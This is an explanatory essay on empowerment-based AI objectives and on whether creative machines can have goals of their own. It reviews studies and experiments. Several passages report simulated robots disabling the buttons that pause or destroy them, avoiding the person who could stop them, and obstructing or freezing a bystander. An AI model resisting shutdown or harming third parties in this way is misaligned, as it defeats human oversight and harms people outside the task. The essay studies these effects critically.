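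Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond to this problem by changing the measure. They argue that channel capacity has no clear connection with the ability to achieve goals, and define a person's power as

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where $C_g(s)$ is the probability that person $h$, starting in situation $s$, would achieve goal $g$ if they pursued it, reduced for delay. The sum covers every goal the person might have, so the robot needn't know the actual one. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which makes reliable success count for more. They suggest a value of 2.

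If a person can choose between two guaranteed outcomes, both measures give 1 bit. If the person instead chooses between two coins, and each coin leads to one of two outcomes of its own with equal probability, empowerment is still 1 bit, because you can always tell from the outcome which coin the person chose. The new measure gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits, because the person can't reliably bring about any of the four outcomes.

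The measure also takes human error into account. In Heitzig and Potham's model of choice, someone who would pick the intended item from a menu of six about 60% of the time has about 1.1 bits of power. With twenty items, the same person picks wrongly so often that their power falls to 0.65 bits, about the same as with two. Channel capacity, by contrast, would keep rising with the length of the menu. An assistant that always prevented landing would also score badly, because landing is one of the goals the pilot might have. These results come from toy models, however, and Heitzig and Potham have yet to test the measure with people.

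In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested an empowering assistant with people. They trained a language model to help programmers by writing text that is easy to predict and stopping where the programmer has a real decision to make. Eighteen people tried this assistant and a comparison assistant on Python problems without knowing which one they were using. The comparison assistant was the same model without this training, limited to about 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion.

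Of the participants, 78% said they would rather use the empowering assistant. Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. But its suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain part of the preference. Ellis and colleagues also ran simulations in which another language model acted as the programmer, and it solved more problems with the empowering assistant than with several assistants limited to short suggestions. This supports the idea that stopping where the programmer has a decision to make helps more than brevity alone. The method is only loosely connected to empowerment, however, because it uses the predictability of the text as a rough upper bound on how much the programmer's next choice could matter.

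### Switching the robot off

A robot that has shut down has no empowerment, so Salge and Polani's use of empowerment for self-preservation gives a robot a reason to avoid being stopped. In their shutdown simulation, a robot maximising only its own empowerment would keep away from the person who could stop it. Human-to-robot transfer counteracts this by counting the person's ability to stop the robot as influence worth preserving, and which of the two prevails depends on their weights. Salge and Polani also consider an immediate shutdown a crude safeguard, since a robot may be doing something vital when a person presses the switch.

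One response is to leave out the robot's own empowerment. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeker, and argue that their method avoids this risk because it is meant for collaboration with humans. That is plausible for a program that only suggests code, but Heitzig and Potham show that a robot that plans ahead can still seek power for itself even if it values only human power.

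In their model, a robot helps a person and can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it disables only the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently, while a pause would interrupt it. It also disables the pause button if it expects the person to use either button too often, or if the person depends too much on the robot.

Obedience emerges in a similar way. If the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and waiting does little harm, the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys, because otherwise the person could not achieve the goal.

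These results give Salge and Polani's conjecture some support, since both obedience and self-protection follow from human power alone. They also make it less reassuring, because the robot judges its usefulness by its own model, and a robot that wrongly believed it was helping would have the same reason to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham reply that such resistance is not clearly undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. But people may want to destroy a robot because its measurements are wrong. Heitzig and Potham recommend that the robot not fully maximise the measure, to allow for such errors, and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

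### Helping one person at another's expense

Salge and Polani's simulations contain one person and one robot. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. In its 5 × 5 grids, a user and a bystander walk to changing goals while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained one version to raise the user's empowerment over three steps and another to infer the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

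| What the assistant can do | Disempowered when it raises user empowerment | Disempowered when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant had no information about the bystander's goal and no incentive to cause harm. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Raising empowerment did less damage than inferring goals, and the difference was statistically significant for the two more capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment version modelled those movements as random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

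The comparison with a random assistant makes these percentages hard to interpret. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by chance, so leaving it counts as disempowerment. The rates therefore include failures to help as well as obstruction.

One remedy is to have the assistant raise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum also weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice.

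Heitzig and Potham propose a rule that protects the people with the least power:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A higher $\xi$ protects the weakest more. When $\xi = 1$, two people with 1 bit each give a total of $P = 0$. If one of them loses that bit, $P$ stays below zero however powerful the other becomes, so the robot could never justify taking one person's last choice to benefit the other. Someone still has to choose $\xi$, and the robot needs a model of everyone its actions might affect, including bystanders it knows little about.

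## Whether a creative machine can have its own goals, and who answers for what it makes

An agent that maximises empowerment does so because a programmer chose that quantity for it. In 2017 Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, asked what a machine would need to act for its own purposes and not only its designer's. They call this capacity intentional agency. They think people have good reason to deny that a machine is creative in its own right if it can't explain its purposes without citing its designer's.

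### The chain of "why?" questions

Guckelsberger and colleagues imagine an interrogation in which a creative program must truthfully answer anything people ask. They put their questions to The Painting Fool, Colton's portrait-painting program. At one exhibition it used a newspaper article to set a simulated mood, which influenced how it painted visitors.

If someone asked the program why it painted a portrait in a certain way, it could truthfully cite the mood and the article. But it read the article because its programmer told it to, and the programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory so that it would appear more creative. The explanation is circular because the program does creative things in order to look creative, which is the programmer's aim.

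Michael Cook and Colton had built software that could give one more answer. It invents preferences, for example for certain colours, and sticks to them, so it can explain a choice by a preference that no programmer wrote down. But a visitor can still ask why it invents preferences, or why they must be consistent, and the answers lead back to the designers.

The nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Guckelsberger and colleagues think the important word is "pretensions", because the machine lacks a motive. The answers would be the same for a program that painted far better than The Painting Fool. As the paper acknowledges, people also take many of their goals from others, but a program of this kind takes all of its goals from others.

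### Why a body or a curiosity drive is not enough

The Painting Fool works by manipulating symbols. Guckelsberger and colleagues rely on John Searle's Chinese Room argument to claim that such a program can't have goals that mean anything to it. In Searle's thought experiment, a person follows rules for arranging Chinese characters and gives sensible replies without understanding Chinese. Philosophers still dispute his conclusion, but the chain of questions doesn't depend on it, because the program's goals would come from someone else even if it understood them.

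Giving the machine a body solves only part of the problem. Shimon, a marimba-playing robot, improvises with a human pianist and treats music as a sequence of movements its arms can make, so its body shapes what it plays. But its designers fixed its goals in advance, and it stops working properly when the pianist departs from the expected pattern.

The next candidate is curiosity. In *Curious Whispers*, a group of small robots make tunes and listen to each other. Each robot prefers tunes that are neither too similar to what it has heard before nor too different, and makes its own when the others offer nothing suitable. The robot computes this preference from its own experience, so the preference qualifies as intrinsic motivation. But the robot's continued existence doesn't depend on tunes. Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why an agent should look for new stimuli instead of hiding in a dark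 room. They reject the answer that people would be curious in its place, because a robot's body and needs differ from a person's.

This result is awkward for research on intrinsic motivation, including Guckelsberger's own, because a drive can meet the technical definition of intrinsic motivation and still be the designer's idea of what a machine should want.

### Two conditions for having goals of one's own

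Guckelsberger and colleagues take their solution from *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. Enactivism is the view that living beings make sense of the world through what they do in it. The branch that Froese and Ziemke follow ties this to survival. An animal, unlike a stone, has to keep acting to get energy and materials, or it will cease to exist. Things in its surroundings are good or bad for it because they affect whether it survives.

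The chain of questions can then end with the answer "because otherwise I would fall apart", which doesn't refer to anyone else's wishes.

Froese and Ziemke set two conditions. The first is constitutive autonomy, a system's capacity to produce and maintain its own identity. A living cell has it, because the cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together. The second is adaptivity, the capacity to detect that breakdown is near and act against it. A system either holds together or doesn't, so constitutive autonomy alone can't provide the graded signal that adaptivity requires. Froese and Ziemke's framework uses Ezequiel Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, which starts from the range of changes a system can survive. Near the edge of that range, the system must distinguish changes that take it towards the edge from changes that take it away, and slow or reverse the first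 kind.

Guckelsberger and colleagues then argue that any system meeting both conditions must be creative. People usually call something creative if it is new and valuable. Here, an action has value if it helps the system hold together. It is new if the system responds to a familiar disturbance in a different way or to one it has never faced before. Each extra mechanism uses energy and material and makes survival harder, so the system can't have a ready-made response to every possible disturbance and must eventually do something new. They call this adaptive creativity and conclude that every living being has it.

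The argument is valid on their definitions, but it depends heavily on how they define novelty. A bacterium that swims towards sugar can follow one simple rule in every drop of water it enters. If a drop contains a disturbance the bacterium has never met, its response counts as new even though the rule has not changed. Many people would want creativity to involve a change in the rule.

### Empowerment as a sign of how close breakdown is

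An engineer who wants to build such a system needs a number that falls as the system approaches breakdown. Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, proposed empowerment as this number. To keep itself going, an agent must resist disturbances and find energy, which it can do only if its actions have effects that it can sense.

A dead agent has no empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) had already treated empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for future fitness.

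An invented example shows how the signal might work. A robot on an open grid senses only its position. Each move uses one unit of battery, standing still uses none, and the robot can't move again once its battery is empty.

| Battery left | Empowerment, lookahead of 2 | Empowerment, lookahead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves | 3.70 bits | 7.79 bits |
| 5 moves | 3.70 bits | 5.93 bits |
| 2 moves | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits |
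| 1 move | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Empty | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With the long lookahead, the number falls steadily as the battery drains, which gives the gradual warning that adaptivity requires. The number doesn't change with the short lookahead until the robot has only one move left. Guckelsberger's game companion had the same problem when it ignored wounds that were not yet fatal.

Empowerment can also be a poor guide to survival. A hibernating animal gives up almost all influence over its surroundings to survive the winter. Measured by empowerment, this would look like a good decision only if the calculation extended into spring. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes the link more cautiously, stating that greater empowerment corresponds "in expectation" to greater integrity of the agent.

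According to Guckelsberger and colleagues, the 2016 simulations showed that an agent maximising empowerment is adaptive and keeps moving away from breakdown even when it is in no immediate danger. They find this promising because an agent that only reacts to emergencies would probably stay close to breakdown. They hypothesise that an agent that keeps improving its position might start to alter its body or surroundings, and so develop more complex kinds of creativity. They also discuss an alternative, Karl Friston's free energy principle, on which organisms act to keep their sensations from becoming too surprising, but they find it unclear whether an agent could use this principle to tell what is good or bad for itself.

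### Objections to the model

A sceptic can ask the "why?" questions of an empowerment maximiser too. It moves towards the charger because that raises its empowerment, and it raises its empowerment because a programmer coded it to do so. Guckelsberger and colleagues can answer that the goal has to concern the system's own existence, but it doesn't matter who put it there. Evolution gave animals their drives, and we still regard those drives as the animals' own.

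That answer works for a cell, which would soon die if it stopped maintaining itself, but it doesn't yet work for an ordinary robot. If someone deleted the robot's empowerment code, it would stand idle but remain intact, because its body was made by a factory and is repaired by a technician. Computing empowerment may therefore help with adaptivity, but it is hard to see how it could supply constitutive autonomy unless the machine also has to produce and repair itself.

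Guckelsberger's game characters are even further from meeting the conditions. A game engine maintains them, and they "die" because a programmer wrote a rule about health points. The 2021 review *Embodiment and Computational Creativity*, by Guckelsberger, Kantosalo and colleagues, reserves this kind of self-maintaining body for physical systems, because only physical forces pose a real threat to it. On that view, no character in a simulated world could have goals of its own in the required sense.

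In the 2017 paper, Guckelsberger and colleagues also share Froese and Ziemke's caution that the two conditions may be necessary but not sufficient. Testing the model would require building a physical agent that can work against its own decay, which they describe as an engineering challenge still to be met. They admit that a large gap separates a minimal agent coping with disturbances from a person making art, and suggest that interaction with other agents will help close it.

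They answer critics who deny that coping is creativity by saying that creativity is a contested concept and that they want to widen its use. They don't object when people call The Painting Fool creative. Their claim is about what a machine needs to be creative for its own reasons. This reply is fair, but it makes part of the dispute about words. Their claim about goals is more substantial, and it wouldn't be affected if everyone reserved "creative" for painters and composers.

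*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction, separating AI systems partly by whether their standards of success and failure come from the agent itself or from outside.

### Judging creativity in unfamiliar bodies

If an agent's values come from the needs of its body, an observer with a very different body may not recognise them. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this difference between bodies the embodiment distance. They expect people to misjudge or miss creative acts by agents unlike themselves, while agents of the same type might value those acts highly. To judge fairly, we would have to adopt the agent's perspective, and they leave open whether inspecting its internal workings would be enough.

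The 2021 review looked for evidence on how bodies affect creativity and its perception. Guckelsberger and colleagues searched the papers of the International Conference on Computational Creativity from 2010 to 2020 for words derived from "embody" and found 99 papers that used them. Of these, 51 used the words only metaphorically, as when an algorithm "embodies" certain values. After further exclusions, they analysed 36 papers. They sorted the bodies into types, such as virtual, physical and animal-like, but couldn't identify a type in seven papers. Four papers involved self-maintaining bodies, and only Guckelsberger's own 2017 paper discussed them for machines.

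None of the reviewed papers offered empirical findings that would generalise to other systems about how a body affects creativity or how people perceive that creativity. The review still concludes that its analysis supports the hypothesis that both effects exist. It found mostly arguments and individual examples, so its closing call for experiments is better founded than that conclusion.

*How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (Linkola, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for experiments on this question. A different body may produce different work, so an experimenter who only compares two robots can't tell whether people are responding to the body or to the work. The framework therefore keeps the creative process the same while varying the robot's body and how much of the creative act people see. One way to keep the process constant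 is to replay recorded movements, but the robot then stops reacting to its surroundings, which might look unnatural.

### The drawing robots experiment

Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues, with Guckelsberger as senior author, applied the framework in *From Product to Producer* (2025). They commissioned still-life drawings from an artist and programmed a plotter (a simple frame that moves a pen) and a six-joint robot arm to copy them. They told the 60 participants that the robots had made the drawings autonomously, and revealed the deception at the end.

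Each participant rated six drawings, one by each of two robots at each of three stages. In the first stage, they saw only the finished drawing. In the second, they watched a video, filmed from below a transparent table, that showed the lines appearing but not the robot. In the third, they watched the robot draw in the same room, next to a camera and the objects it was supposedly looking at. They rated the creativity of what they observed from 0 to 100, using their own idea of creativity.

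| What participants saw | Plotter | Robot arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing only | 49.47 | 47.12 | 48.29 |
| Drawing and video of the lines | 53.72 | 51.85 | 52.78 |
| Drawing and robot at work | 59.90 | 57.15 | 58.53 |

Ratings rose significantly with the video (by 4.49 points, p = 0.031) and again with the robot (by another 5.75, p = 0.014). The difference between the robots was not significant (p = 0.059) and hardly changed from stage to stage. It was present even when participants could see neither robot, so it probably came from the drawings. The arm was harder to control than the plotter, and some people noticed its shaky grip on the pen.

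The main weakness is that everyone saw the drawing alone first and the robot last, because seeing the robot early would have influenced the other ratings. People may have given higher scores later because they had grown used to the task or had spent longer looking. Pennanen and colleagues think it more likely that the effects of familiarity cancelled out, since people would also notice more flaws and find the drawings less novel. Using a separate group for each stage could settle this, but would need many more participants.

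The result for the robots' shape counts only weakly against the idea of embodiment distance. Participants found the arm more lifelike and likeable than the plotter but didn't rate its work as more creative. But neither machine looks much like a person. More importantly, the 2017 claim was about agents whose values arise from their bodies, and these robots had no values. The experiment tests a broader version of the idea, that people prefer any machine that looks more like them.

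In exploratory analyses, people with more experience using AI gave lower creativity ratings, while those with more experience of robots gave higher ones. Some participants said that much of the creativity in a still life lies in choosing and arranging the objects, which the robots had not done.

### Credit, responsibility and creative work

The experiment shows how easily a machine can receive credit for a person's work. An artist made every creative decision in those drawings, but the ratings went up when people saw the robot. Pennanen and colleagues point out that designers already use such staging, for example when painting software shows a moving human hand. They hope their findings will make the public more aware of the effect.

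In Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative?*, Guckelsberger says that if designers make a system seem more creative without changing how it performs, "we could question whether that's actually a good thing". The article adds that doing this might keep people engaged when they create with a system, but in other settings could deceive them about what it can do. Guckelsberger believes that knowing about this bias in how people judge creativity helps users as well as designers.

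Guckelsberger and his colleagues had already touched on authorship in 2017, when they doubted that existing systems fully own what they make, since those systems can't justify why they made it. This is a claim about creativity, and they draw no legal conclusion from it. If it is right, though, it would be odd to hold such a program responsible for its output but not the people who set its goals.

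Having its own goals would not be enough to make a machine responsible either. By the paper's standard, a bacterium is an intentional agent, but nobody holds a bacterium responsible for an infection. Responsibility normally requires the ability to understand what one is doing to others, and neither of the two conditions includes that ability.

A machine that met the conditions could even be harder to answer for. Its basic purpose would be to keep itself in existence, so it would have a reason to resist being switched off. Salge and Polani faced the same difficulty with robots. The 2017 paper considers this purpose only as a source of creativity, but the 2021 review warns that creative behaviour arising from intrinsic motivation is often hard to predict, and that researchers must be particularly careful when people will interact with the machine. Surprises may be welcome in an art installation,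 but less so in a household robot.

*On the Machine Condition and its Creative Expression* (2020), by Colton, Pease, Guckelsberger and two others, discusses responsibility more directly. It proposes that machines make art about their own existence to help people understand technology. In its main example, someone spills coffee on a laptop that is generating pictures, and the program later restarts on a desktop computer. The program could then make a picture about how suddenly its circumstances can change, or about how a person can stop its work by accident. The paper observes that although the machine does the work, "it holds no responsibility for whether the work gets done".

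They also require that the event in such art really happened during the machine's normal work. They criticise projects in which an artist programs a machine to detect that nobody is watching and then describes it as suffering, because this teaches people nothing about machines. They take no position on whether machines can feel, and mention as an open moral issue that people would be the ones deciding what the "machine condition" is.

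By the standard of the 2017 paper, the goals behind this art would still come from the program's designers. The program would have painted the coffee ultimately because they wanted the public to understand computers. Colton and colleagues accept that no existing system has the kind of autonomy that philosophers consider fundamental to human creative work. The proposal doesn't require that autonomy, since a machine can report what happened to it without having any stake in the outcome.

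Guckelsberger has also studied how creative AI affects people who do creative work for a living. "An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation" (2023), written with Veera Vimpari, Annakaisa Kultima and Perttu Hämäläinen, is an interview study of how game professionals saw and used image generators in the early period of these tools. His *Curriculum Vitae* of September 2025 lists a follow-up in progress that brings together qualitative research on how generative AI affects game production. He also co-supervises a doctoral project on the use of generative AI in screenwriting.

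Guckelsberger also joined the AI ethics advisory board of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2024 and a committee on the ethics of AI in research at the Finnish National Board for Research Integrity in 2025.
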